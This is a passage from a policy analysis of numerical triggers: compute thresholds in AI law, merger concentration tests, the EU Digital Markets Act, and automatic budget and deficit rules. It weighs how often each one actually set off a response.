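A concentration threshold affects how developers behave, whereas the Sahm rule doesn't affect whether anyone loses or keeps a job. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control, which became known as Goodhart's law. The Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published a year later, gives a general reason for such failures. People act on their expectations of policy, so a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another.

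The lead-time example is open to both objections. Suppose analysts found, before there was any law, that a developer with 30 per cent of the chips usually gains 8 percentage points a year. Once the law passes, the leading developer may rent computing power through partners, so that its recorded share stays at 29 per cent while its real share keeps rising. Or it may buy chips faster before the law takes effect, making the 8-point estimate too low. Past data can't show which of these will happen.

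There is good evidence that firms respond to legal thresholds. Several French labour regulations apply once a firm has 50 employees, and the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in 2016 that unusually many firms stop at 49. Some may have chosen to stay small, while others may have underreported their headcount.

If a 30 per cent threshold leads a developer to really stop at 29, the law has prevented further concentration without anyone opening an inquiry. But if the developer moves its chips to an affiliate, the law has only made concentration harder to see. Economists can detect a cluster of French firms below 50 employees because there are thousands of firms. Half a dozen leading AI developers are too few to form a visible cluster, so the statistics office would have to examine each one's contracts and ownership.

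Self-assessment makes evasion even easier. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* mentions an earlier New York AI policy that let companies decide whether the rules covered them. This led to widespread "null compliance", where outsiders cannot tell whether a company is exempt or ignoring the law.

### How thresholds age: the case of training compute

AI law already has numerical thresholds, most of them based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, and data centre owners may be able to check it. Compute also rises with spending, so these thresholds mostly apply to companies that can afford to comply.

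The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so may pose systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft or attack. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model itself, even if the developer hasn't notified it.

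The notification duty can begin before training starts. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of part of the act's preamble, explains that training takes considerable planning and that developers allocate the computing power in advance. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer usually knows one to three weeks before the final training run that it will cross the notification threshold. They suggest a first notification once the developer has allocated the computing power, typically three to four weeks before training, with fuller reports afterwards. A concentration trigger could likewise count chips on order as well as chips in use. If that gave a year's extra warning, the threshold in the first example could rise from 30 per cent to 38 per cent.

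The 10²⁵ threshold is outdated. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10²⁶ because it would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. But at the growth rates they report, training compute rises tenfold in about a year and a half, so the new threshold would soon cover too many models as well.

Better algorithms, by contrast, are a reason to lower the threshold. At the slowest rate of improvement that Barnett cites, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations in 2023 could be matched two years later with about 10²⁴. A fixed threshold therefore becomes too low to pick out the most advanced models and too high to catch a given level of danger. Whether to raise or lower it depends on its purpose. Erben and colleagues would use it to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which calls for raising it.

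Training compute is also becoming a weaker guide to capability. Developers now get better results by letting a model compute for longer when it answers a question, which doesn't count as training. They can also train a small model on a larger one's output. Erben and colleagues warn that each legal definition of compute gives developers a reason to design models that meet its wording but not its purpose. The researchers would count all computation that directly contributes to the finished model, unless a specific exclusion applies.

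The Commission can change the figure without new legislation, and it must do so "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It has no deadline, so it can leave an outdated figure in place by not deciding. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, while experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Because both groups wanted the number changed, it can be hard to tell an honest revision from a convenient one. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes the amendments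 that took effect on 27 July 2026, still lists 10²⁵. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses the higher figure, covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Every developer of such a model must publish a basic report when it releases one. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a full framework for managing catastrophic risk. The revenue test includes affiliated companies, so a developer can't avoid it by splitting into smaller ones. The Legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that this could require further legislation. According to a California Assembly analysis,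 the state's Department of Technology may advise on redefining who is covered, but the Legislature has to make the change.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published three months before the law, advised against using training compute alone and suggested using it, if at all, as an easy first filter for companies that deserve a closer look. It also warned against general measures of company size, because a small developer can build an influential model. It recommended choosing a metric that matches the purpose of the rule, then checking when officials can first measure it, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can verify it.

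A threshold based on a developer's share of computing power should stay useful longer than one based on a fixed number of operations, since a share doesn't rise just because everyone buys more chips. The definition of "frontier" chips will still need revising, because a regulator that keeps counting an obsolete model could report falling concentration while one company buys most of the new chips.

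### Ways to reduce misfires

Using several indicators is the most obvious improvement, but its effect depends on how the law combines them. Take two tests, each with the accuracy assumed earlier, and suppose that their errors are independent. For 100 cases, of which 5 are heading for lock-in, the results are:

| What sets off the response | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
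|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 4 | 9.5 | 30% |
| Both indicators together | 3.2 | 0.95 | 77% |
| Either indicator | 4.8 | 18.05 | 21% |

Requiring both indicators would suit the costly response in the earlier example, which needed a probability of 40 per cent, though it would miss nearly two of the five dangerous cases. Accepting either would suit the light response, which needed 17 per cent. The improvement is much smaller if the errors are linked, for example because both indicators rely on the same developer's returns. A measure of chips and a survey of customers who could switch supplier would make a better pair. The economists Pascal Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez tried something similar with the Sahm rule by adding job vacancies to unemployment. *Sahm rule* reports that their version usually signals earlier and works for recessions back to 1930.

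A separate stand-down level works only if it lies further below the threshold than the usual measurement error. If the quarterly share can be wrong by 3 points either way, a response that starts at 40 per cent shouldn't end at 38. A law could also require two high readings in a row before the response starts. This would remove some false alarms, but if the share rises 8 points a year, the threshold would have to be 2 points lower to make up for each extra quarter of waiting.

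Scheduled reviews can keep the threshold from becoming outdated. Erben and colleagues suggest two reviews a year, or a threshold that moves with the frontier, such as one-tenth of the largest known training run. A formula removes the need for a fresh decision each time, but it depends on developers disclosing their largest runs. Reviews give developers regular chances to lobby for a higher threshold, so a change should apply only to later readings and not release a developer that has already crossed the old one.

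Random measurement makes evasion riskier. If the statistics office counts chips on the last day of each quarter, a developer can end some leases the day before and renew them the day after. It can't do this if the office picks the day at random. Random audits need fines large enough to deter false returns. If an audit has a one-in-four chance of catching a false return, the fine must exceed four times what the developer gains by filing it.

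It makes more sense to publish the threshold and the method, and to keep only the dates and places of inspection secret. A secret threshold would make it harder for developers to stop just below it, but they couldn't know what the law required of them, and nobody outside the government would notice if it ignored a crossing.

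## Do concentration thresholds make competition authorities act?

Competition law has used numerical thresholds for decades, so it is a close test of the 40 per cent law in the earlier examples. The US Department of Justice has published limits on market concentration since 1968, and the European Union began applying a numerical test to large digital platforms in 2023. The American limits make it easier for the government to win a lawsuit but leave it free not to sue. The European test requires a company to report that it has crossed the threshold and the European Commission to decide within 45 working days.

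### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share of the market. For five firms with shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent, it is

30² + 25² + 20² + 15² + 10² = 2,250.

A monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the firm with 30 per cent of the market contributes 40 per cent of the index. If the two smallest firms merge, their contributions of 225 and 100 are replaced by a single contribution of 625, and the index rises by 300 to 2,550. In general, a merger of firms with shares a and b adds 2ab.

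The answer depends on what counts as the market. Suppose the merging firms persuade a judge that the market is twice as large, and that many small companies supply the other half. Their shares fall to 7.5 and 5 per cent, and the merger adds only 75 points to the concentration index. Much of the argument in merger cases is therefore about how to define the market.

### The American presumption against mergers

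In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court blocked a merger that would have given one bank at least 30 per cent of commercial banking in the Philadelphia area. It held that courts must block a merger that creates a firm with an undue market share and significantly increases concentration, unless evidence clearly shows that the merger is unlikely to harm competition. The Court did not set a minimum for an undue share, but it was sure that 30 per cent was enough. The Department of Justice, later joined by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), set exact thresholds in its guidelines.

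| Guidelines | Mergers that the agencies presume harmful or would normally challenge |
|---|---|
| 1968 | The four largest firms hold at least 75% of the market, and a firm with 4% buys another with 4%, one with 10% buys one with 2%, or one with 15% buys one with 1%. Looser limits apply in less concentrated markets |
| 1982 | HHI above 1,800 after the merger, and a rise of at least 100 |
| 2010 | HHI above 2,500, and a rise of more than 200 |
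| 2023 | HHI above 1,800, and a rise of more than 100; or a merged firm with more than 30% of the market, and the same rise |

The merger in the example exceeds all of these limits, but the 2010 one by only 50 points. If a firm with 15 per cent of the market instead bought one with 5 per cent, raising the index from 2,200 to 2,350, the agencies would have presumed harm in 2023 but not in 2010.

The 2023 guidelines still appear to apply in December 2026. According to Wohlleben's *The Structural Presumption* (2025), Andrew Ferguson, whom President Trump appointed to chair the FTC, kept them because guidelines "work best when there's some stability". Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a handbook for lawyers, also sets out the 2023 version.

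Suppose the firms with 15 and 10 per cent announce their merger, and an agency decides to sue. It first has to persuade a judge that it has defined the market correctly. If the index comes to 2,550, with a rise of 300, the judge presumes that the merger would harm competition. The firms have to produce evidence against this, for example that new competitors could easily enter or that past sales exaggerate their strength. If they succeed, the agency has to reply with further evidence.

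In *United States v. Baker Hughes* (1990), a federal appeals court held that the presumption shifts only the burden of producing evidence, and that the government must still persuade the judge. The government lost the case even though the merger raised the index from 2,878 to 4,303.

The guidelines don't bind judges either. A review by the law firm Covington, *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025), found that nearly all the opinions citing the 2023 guidelines cited them for principles already in earlier versions. This is good evidence that courts accept a structural presumption, but weak evidence that they accept the lower 2023 thresholds.

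The presumption also covers only mergers. Suppose the largest firm in the example grows from 30 to 50 per cent by winning customers, and the others shrink to 18, 14, 11 and 7. The index rises by 940, over three times as much as in the merger, but the presumption does not apply because no firm has bought another. To act against the largest firm, the government would have to prove that the firm has monopoly power and gained or kept it by improperly excluding rivals, since winning customers with a better product is lawful.

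Companies may also be able to take over a rival's business by hiring its staff rather than through a conventional merger. Mondaq's *Merger Enforcement Under Trump 2.0* reports that the agencies are considering new rules for these "acquihires" because companies may structure them to avoid having to report a deal.

### Do the agencies follow their own numbers?

The FTC has published data on the mergers between competitors that it investigated in depth from 1996 to 2011. It challenged nearly every merger that would have left a single firm, and a smaller proportion of those that would have left more. It was also more likely to act when customers had complained strongly or when the companies had predicted harm to competition in their own documents. For most of this period the official concentration threshold was 1,800, but the FTC often closed investigations of mergers somewhat above it. The economist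 John Kwoka found that by 2008 to 2011 it had almost entirely stopped challenging mergers that left five or more significant competitors.

The agencies raised the threshold to 2,500 in 2010, largely to match how they were already enforcing the law. Carl Shapiro, an economist who helped write the 2010 guidelines, told ION Analytics that the agencies would need far more resources to enforce the lower thresholds of 2023, and that lowering them without changing enforcement would only widen the gap between the guidelines and practice.

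Political pressure also affects whether agencies act. *Bureaucracy and Politics in FTC Merger Challenges* (Coate, Higgins and McChesney, 1990) studied the FTC's internal files from the 1980s and found that both concentration and pressure from Congress made a challenge more likely. In 2026, according to Mondaq, states and legislators were examining several Department of Justice merger decisions over alleged political interference, and several senior officials had left after disagreements within the department. How well an agency can resist such pressure depends partly on its independence from the president. If a federal agency doesn't act, states and private parties can still sue over a merger, and Mondaq reports that they have begun to fill the gaps they see in federal enforcement.

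These records probably understate the effect of the thresholds, because companies that expect a challenge may never propose the merger, and unproposed mergers don't appear in the FTC's data.

Whether the thresholds are in the right place is a separate question. Nocke and Whinston (2022), in *Concentration Thresholds for Horizontal Mergers*, argue that a screen for price increases should look only at the change in the index and ignore its level. To see why, suppose that all firms sell the same product and choose how much to make. A firm with share s then earns a margin of s/ε of the price, where ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. With ε = 2 and a price of 100, a firm with 15 per cent of the market has a unit cost of 92.5, and a firm with 10 per cent has a unit cost of 95. If they merge, the price will stay at 100 only if the new firm, with 25 per cent,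 can produce at 87.5, which is about 5 per cent below the lower of the two original costs. The other firms' shares don't enter the calculation, so the required cost cut is the same however concentrated the rest of the market is.

Nocke and Whinston also used data on the American beer industry and concluded that the thresholds then in force might allow many mergers that harm consumers. Wohlleben similarly finds that a test based only on the change in concentration may do better than the 2023 guidelines at detecting mergers that let a firm raise prices by itself. A stricter test doesn't appear to be better at detecting mergers that help firms raise prices together.

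These studies are about prices, which are only part of what a reversibility trigger is meant to protect. A merger can leave prices unchanged and still remove the last company customers could switch to. The level of concentration may therefore matter more for reversibility than for prices.

### Proposals to break up concentrated industries

Several American proposals would have reached firms that grew without merging, by letting courts break up concentrated industries based on a numerical test, without proof of misconduct. The economist Carl Kaysen and the lawyer Donald Turner made the first in their book *Antitrust Policy* (1959). Turner later ran the Department of Justice's antitrust division, which issued the 1968 merger guidelines. Also in 1968, a White House task force under Phil Neal, dean of the University of Chicago Law School, drafted a Concentrated Industries Act. Senator Philip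 Hart of Michigan introduced the Industrial Reorganization Act in 1972.

| Proposal | Numerical test | Response | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaysen and Turner | One firm has at least 50% of sales, or four or fewer have at least 80%, for five years | A court could break up the firms | Economies of scale, valid patents, better products or processes |
| Neal Report | Four or fewer firms have at least 70% of a large market in seven of the last ten years, including four of the last five | A court would reduce each firm with more than 15% to no more than 12% | Loss of substantial economies of scale |
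| Hart's bill | Four or fewer firms have at least 50% of sales in any one of the last three years | A special court could order a break-up | Valid patents, loss of substantial economies |

Hart's bill also presumed monopoly power if a company earned more than 15 per cent on its net worth after tax for five years running, or if there had been no substantial price competition for three years. The firms in the worked example would have met all three concentration tests if their shares had lasted, because the four largest hold 90 per cent.

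The waiting periods in the first two proposals guarded against false alarms, but they would be far too long for a fast-moving market. A developer that reached 50 per cent of the market and then gained 8 points a year would have 90 per cent by the end of Kaysen and Turner's five-year period.

The economist Harold Demsetz made the most influential argument against these plans. Their supporters relied on studies showing that concentrated industries earned higher profits, which they read as a sign that the leading firms were colluding. In *Industry Structure, Market Rivalry, and Public Policy* (1973), Demsetz replied that the leading firms might have lower costs instead. To tell the two explanations apart, he proposed looking at small firms' profits. If large firms collude to raise the price, small firms in the same industry can charge more too, so their profits should also rise. In US tax data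 for 1963, large firms' returns rose with concentration but small firms' did not. Demsetz concluded that breaking up such industries would often penalise efficiency and raise costs.

The test isn't conclusive, because small firms may have higher costs or sell inferior products, and so gain little from collusion among the large ones. But it undermined the assumption that concentration alone was evidence of harm. A numerical threshold may also discourage competition before anyone applies it, since a firm with 48 per cent of sales has a reason to stop trying to win customers.

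Demsetz's argument is weaker when the concern is reversibility, because a lead that a developer earns by making better models may still become impossible to undo. In that case a response is still needed, but his argument favours lighter remedies than a break-up, such as requiring the company to let customers move their data elsewhere.

None of the proposals became law. The Neal task force reported only months before President Johnson left office, and one of its members, Robert Bork, dissented. President Nixon's own task force, under the economist George Stigler, declined to endorse breaking up concentrated industries. Hart held years of hearings, but his bill never reached a Senate vote. The bill named seven industries for study, including cars, steel, energy and computers, which gave many of the country's largest companies a common reason to oppose it. By then economists were also divided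 over the evidence. The episode fits the pattern Cukierman and colleagues described for exchange rates, in which the most binding commitments are the hardest to adopt.

### The Digital Markets Act

In ordinary merger control, the EU gives numbers less weight than the United States does. According to the National Law Review's *European Commission Publishes Draft Revised Merger Guidelines*, the Commission's draft of April 2026 calls a market share between 40 and 50 per cent "high", but treats such labels only as reference points. For large digital platforms the EU took the opposite course. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper", an important gateway between businesses and their customers, if it meets these tests:

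- **Size.** The company had a turnover of at least €7.5 billion in the EU in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. It must also offer the same service in at least three member states.
- **Users.** The service had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- **Duration.** The service reached both user figures in each of the last three financial years.

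The company has to notify the Commission within two months of meeting the tests. Once the Commission has complete information, it has 45 working days to designate the company, which then has six months to comply with a list of duties, such as letting users take their data elsewhere. If the company doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate it.

The company can try to rebut the presumption, but the act's preamble rules out arguments about efficiency or market definition, which take up much of an American merger case. If the company's evidence clearly calls the presumption into question, the Commission can open an investigation, which should take about five months.

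The Commission kept to the timetable in the first round. Companies notified it by 3 July 2023, it designated 22 services belonging to six companies on 6 September, and the duties applied from March 2024. Another seven services met the numerical tests but were not designated. The Commission accepted the arguments against designating Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's browser at once, and accepted those for Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service after investigating. It therefore judged about a quarter of the threshold crossings to be false alarms.

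ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, argued in its rebuttal, among other things, that its market value came mostly from its business in China. The rebuttal failed, and the EU's General Court rejected ByteDance's challenge to its designation in July 2024. The court had already refused to suspend the designation, so the duties applied while the case continued.

The act also has a stand-down rule, which the Commission has used. In April 2025 it released Facebook Marketplace from designation because the service had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024, which is below the act's threshold. Meta had helped bring the number down by taking steps to stop businesses from selling to consumers there.

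This is much better evidence that a trigger can make an authority act than anything in the American record. However, the first six gatekeepers were five American companies and one Chinese one, so the Commission didn't have to act against a European company. Designation also doesn't guarantee compliance. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million for breaching duties that had applied for more than a year.

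### Cloud computing and AI

The numerical tests have worked less well for cloud computing, on which AI developers rely. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure don't meet them. Counting end users suits a social network better than a cloud service, which businesses buy and end users may never have heard of. The DMA lets the Commission investigate and designate a service that doesn't meet the tests, as it did with Apple's iPadOS in 2024.

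The Commission opened investigations of both cloud services in November 2025. It took the preliminary view that both should be gatekeepers, citing their entrenched customers, the high cost of switching and the growing importance of their AI tools in customers' choice of cloud provider (European Commission, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). The final decision was still pending at the end of November 2026, when unnamed sources expected it within weeks, according to CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*. Even if the Commission decided in December, the duties would apply only from June 2027, about 19 months after the investigations opened. Gatekeepers in the first round had to comply about eight months after notifying the Commission.

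An HHI threshold might have missed these services too. CNA gives the global market shares as 28 per cent for AWS, 21 for Azure and 14 for Google Cloud, which together contribute 1,421 to the index. The index would exceed 1,800 only if about three companies held nearly all of the remaining 37 per cent. It measures how customers are divided between suppliers, but not how hard it would be for them to leave.

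Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has more discretion. Its own inquiry into cloud services recommended investigating AWS and Azure under the country's digital markets law, but in March 2026 the authority chose to discuss voluntary steps with the two companies instead, according to Macfarlanes' *Windows Of Opportunity* (2026). It hasn't ruled out an investigation, and in October it proposed to designate Microsoft's business software, which would let it address how Microsoft licenses programs for use on rival clouds.

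The DMA's list of services includes virtual assistants and search engines but doesn't list AI models separately, and by early December 2026 the Commission had not announced the designation of any AI chatbot under the DMA. It did designate ChatGPT on 31 August, but under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on harmful content and other risks to society. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that this law also has a threshold of 45 million monthly users and that ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. These include assessing risks to elections and public security, but they don't require OpenAI to open its market to competitors.

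This designation was slow even though the figures were public. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put the number of EU users of ChatGPT's search function at 159.1 million. OpenAI had already reported about 120 million for the six months to September 2025, well over the threshold. The Commission had to decide whether a chatbot that searches the web counts as a search engine, and the Digital Services Act, unlike the DMA, sets no deadline for designating a service.

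### How long a remedy takes without a trigger

Google's search engine allows a direct comparison, because the United States sued over it while the EU designated it under the DMA. The Department of Justice filed its complaint in October 2020, and the trial took place in autumn 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*. Badini (2025) reports in *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* that Judge Amit Mehta ruled on 5 August 2024 that Google was an unlawful monopolist, gave his opinion on remedies on 2 September 2025 and issued the final judgment on 5 December 2025, a little over five years after the complaint.

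The judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. According to the Department of Justice, he banned exclusive distribution contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with rivals, with both remedies lasting six years. The ban also covers the Gemini app, an AI assistant that didn't exist when the government sued. Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) reports that Google must annually renegotiate any contract that makes its search engine or AI app the default on a device.

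The remedies still weren't fully in place in October 2026, when the judge said he was concerned about the delay (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). Both sides have appealed. The government objects that the judgment lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, 2026, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*). The appeals court will hear arguments in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*), more than six years after the complaint.

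The Commission proposed the DMA in December 2020, two months after the American lawsuit began. Google's duties under it, which include sharing search data with rivals, applied from March 2024. The EU passed the new law, designated Google and brought its duties into force in three years and three months, before the American court had ruled on whether Google had broken antitrust law. The difference in practice is smaller than these dates suggest, because the Commission had to open further proceedings in January 2026 to specify what data Google must share, and Google remains by far the largest search engine in Europe.

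The American timetable would be far too slow to stop the developer in the lead-time example. The developer's share of computing power rises by 8 points a year, so it would gain 48 points in the six years after a complaint. If the point of no return is 70 per cent, the government would have to sue by the time the share reached 22 per cent. American courts rarely find monopoly power in a firm with less than half the market, and the developer would take another three and a half years to reach that size.

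## Do automatic triggers in budgets and banking fire as written?

Budgets and banking have some of the longest-running numerical triggers. Several go further than anything in competition law because the law specifies the response, such as a uniform cut in spending or the closure of a bank within 90 days, and no authority has to win a lawsuit first. A few have worked nearly every year for decades, but others have never taken effect, usually because the legislature that wrote them voted to avoid them.

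### The deficit limits of 1985

The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act limited the US federal deficit to $171.9 billion in the 1986 fiscal year and lowered the limit to zero by 1991. If the forecast deficit was too high, the president had to order a "sequester", which cut most spending programmes by a uniform percentage. Social Security pensions and some programmes for the poor were exempt.

The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* points out that the act contained no measures to reduce the deficit. Congress passed it together with an increase in the government's borrowing limit, and did the same with the budget triggers of 2010 and 2011. Each time, legislators who wanted lower deficits got a promise of future cuts in return for allowing more borrowing.

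Congress had the Comptroller General, who heads its audit office, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), decide how much to cut. He compared the deficit forecasts of Congress and the White House and gave the president a figure that the president had to follow. After a lower court ruled against this arrangement, President Reagan said in a statement, available from the American Presidency Project, that he had doubted it when he signed the bill.

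The Supreme Court also ruled against it in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). Congress could remove the Comptroller General for reasons such as inefficiency, so the Court held that he answered to Congress and could not exercise executive power, even though Congress had never removed one. The act's fallback required Congress to pass the cuts as an ordinary law, so they were no longer automatic. In 1987 Congress restored the automatic cuts by giving the determination to the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

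The sequester depended on the deficit forecast at the start of the year rather than the actual deficit at the end, so an optimistic forecast could prevent it. Congress also shifted payments between years, for example by moving a military payday a few days earlier, into the previous fiscal year.

Sequesters began in three of the five years from 1986 to 1990, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Budget Sequesters*. They were meant to save $11.7 billion, $20.0 billion and $16.1 billion. A budget agreement cancelled the second, and a later law reduced the third to $4.55 billion. In those three years the deficit still exceeded its limit by about $60 billion on average. By autumn 1990 the deficit law required cuts of roughly a third in the programmes it covered, and Congress replaced the deficit limits with limits on spending.

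### Pay-as-you-go since 2010

Under the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010, automatic cuts depend on the laws Congress passes, not on the size of the deficit. OMB records the estimated deficit effects of new tax and benefit laws on two scorecards, which average them over five and ten years. A law that adds $10 billion to deficits over five years counts as $2 billion in each of those years on the five-year scorecard. If either scorecard shows a net cost for the coming year when Congress ends its session, the president must order cuts large enough to offset it.

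No president has ever had to order spending cuts under the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) counts 82 laws from 2010 to 2025 whose effects Congress kept off the scorecards in whole or in part. In some, Congress designated the spending an emergency, and in others it stated that the spending would not count. Congress erased existing balances in another five laws. All these laws together removed $12.07 trillion from the five-year scorecard.

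The largest erasure followed the tax and spending law of July 2025. The laws of that session added $2.65 trillion to deficits over five years, or $529 billion a year. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO* estimated that this would normally have led to cuts of up to $200 billion. The PAYGO law limits the cut to Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, to 4 per cent and exempts many other programmes. The Congressional Budget Office (2025) concluded that the cuts required of the remaining programmes would significantly exceed the money available to cut. The required cuts therefore could not be made in full, which made cancelling them easier to justify.

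In November 2025 Congress set both scorecards to zero in a bill that ended a government shutdown. This needed 60 votes in the Senate, whereas the tax law had needed only a simple majority. Romina Boccia of the Cato Institute, a think tank, told the news service The Center Square that Congress put the erasure in that bill to get those 60 votes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress used government funding bill to ‘erase’ $3.4 trillion in deficits*. A supermajority is a weaker safeguard if legislators can attach an override to a bill that people urgently want. In January 2026 OMB (2026) reported, correctly, that neither scorecard showed a net cost and that no cuts were required.

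The law may still have had some effect. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Congress to Wipe $3.4 Trillion from PAYGO Scorecard* credits it with stopping many bills before Congress considered them. Nobody can count those bills reliably, and the trillions of dollars that Congress exempted suggest that the law mostly stopped bills few legislators badly wanted.

### The cuts that took effect in 2013

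The Budget Control Act of 2011 directed a bipartisan committee to find at least $1.2 trillion in savings over ten years. If Congress hadn't passed a plan by January 2012, automatic cuts would begin a year later, half in defence, which Republicans wanted to protect, and half in other programmes. The cuts were meant to be so unattractive that both parties would prefer to agree on a plan.

The committee failed. President Obama said he would veto any attempt to cancel the cuts without a balanced replacement, and the parties could not agree on one. They delayed the cuts by two months, and on 1 March 2013 Obama ordered cuts of $85 billion for the rest of the fiscal year. Most defence programmes lost about 8 per cent, and Medicare payments fell by 2 per cent.

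The 2013 cuts went ahead because the parties were deadlocked, and each would have cancelled the cuts only on terms that the other rejected. The trigger was originally meant to force an agreement, and it failed to do so. In 2025, by contrast, the majority that had passed the tax law also wanted to cancel its consequences, and enough senators from the other party accepted this to end the shutdown.

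Congress soon made exceptions. When unpaid leave for air traffic controllers began to delay flights in April 2013, Congress took less than a week to pass a bill that let the aviation agency move money and end the leave. Later laws also raised the limits on annual spending. But Congress has repeatedly extended the cuts to Medicare and other benefit programmes, which were due to end in 2021 (OMB, 2025). According to the Congressional Research Service, the cuts now run through the 2032 fiscal year. Each extension counts as a future saving, which legislators can use to pay for something else today.

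### Medicare's warning and the board that never met

Medicare has a funding trigger that does not automatically cut spending. Every year its trustees forecast whether general government revenue, as defined in a 2003 law, will pay for more than 45 per cent of the programme's costs in any of the next seven fiscal years. If they forecast this two years running, they issue a "Medicare funding warning". The president then has to propose legislation, and Congress has to consider it quickly but need not pass anything.

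The Social Security and Medicare Trustees' *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026) contains the ninth warning in a row, following an earlier seven between 2007 and 2013. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Trigger*, by the time of the 2021 warning presidents had sent one proposal and Congress had enacted nothing in response. Presidents were required to respond to ten warnings by then, so they had complied with one in ten.

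The only proposal came from George W. Bush's administration in February 2008, although Bush had suggested when he signed the 2003 law that the executive would not necessarily respond to a warning (Senate Budget Committee's *The ABC&D's of the Trigger*, 2008). The House of Representatives avoided its own duty by suspending the procedure for two years in January 2009 (Congressional Research Service, 2009). The trustees have continued to make the determination honestly, but doing so has no effect on what happens next.

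Congress tried a stronger design in 2010. If Medicare's chief actuary forecast that spending per person would grow faster than a target, an Independent Payment Advisory Board of 15 experts would have to propose savings. If the board did not, the health secretary would write the proposal, so leaving the board empty couldn't stop the response. The secretary would then carry out the savings unless Congress replaced or blocked them under special rules.

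Critics called the board a way of rationing care, and doctors' and hospitals' groups lobbied against it. No president ever nominated a member. Spending grew slowly enough that the actuary never found that it had exceeded the target, and Congress repealed the board in February 2018. Its opponents had eight years to remove a response they expected to dislike, and they succeeded before any determination triggered it.

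### Europe's 3 per cent limit

EU countries agreed in the 1990s to keep their deficits below 3 per cent of national output, with some exceptions. The EU's statistics office checks each government's figures and the European Commission proposes what to do, but the member states' finance ministers decide whether a country has broken the rule and whether to impose a sanction. A country that uses the euro can be fined if it keeps failing to act.

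Germany and France both exceeded the EU's budget deficit limit in 2002 and 2003. In November 2003 the European Commission proposed moving both countries a step closer to sanctions. Each could vote on the other's case but not its own, and the proposals failed to get the required majority of EU finance ministers. The ministers instead put the deficit procedures against both countries on hold. The EU's Court of Justice annulled that decision in 2004, but also held that it was lawful for the ministers not to adopt the Commission's proposals. In 2005 the EU loosened the rules.

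The EU introduced reversed majority voting in 2011 in response to this weakness. A sanction proposed by the Commission now takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within ten days. A qualified majority now means at least 55 per cent of the voting countries, with at least 65 per cent of their population. Suppose countries with 60 per cent of the population support a fine and those with 40 per cent oppose it. The fine would fail under the ordinary rule because its supporters fall short of 65 per cent, but it stands under the reversed rule because its opponents also fall short of that threshold.

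The rule faced its first serious test in July 2016, when the ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits. The normal fine was 0.2 per cent of output, or about €2 billion for Spain. The Commission proposed a fine of zero, citing the countries' economic difficulties and promises of reform, and the ministers agreed. Reversed voting also protected this decision, since the ministers would have needed a qualified majority to reject it. The new rule had mostly moved discretion from the ministers to the Commission. Its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, had used the words "because it is France" that spring to explain why the Commission gave France extra leeway.

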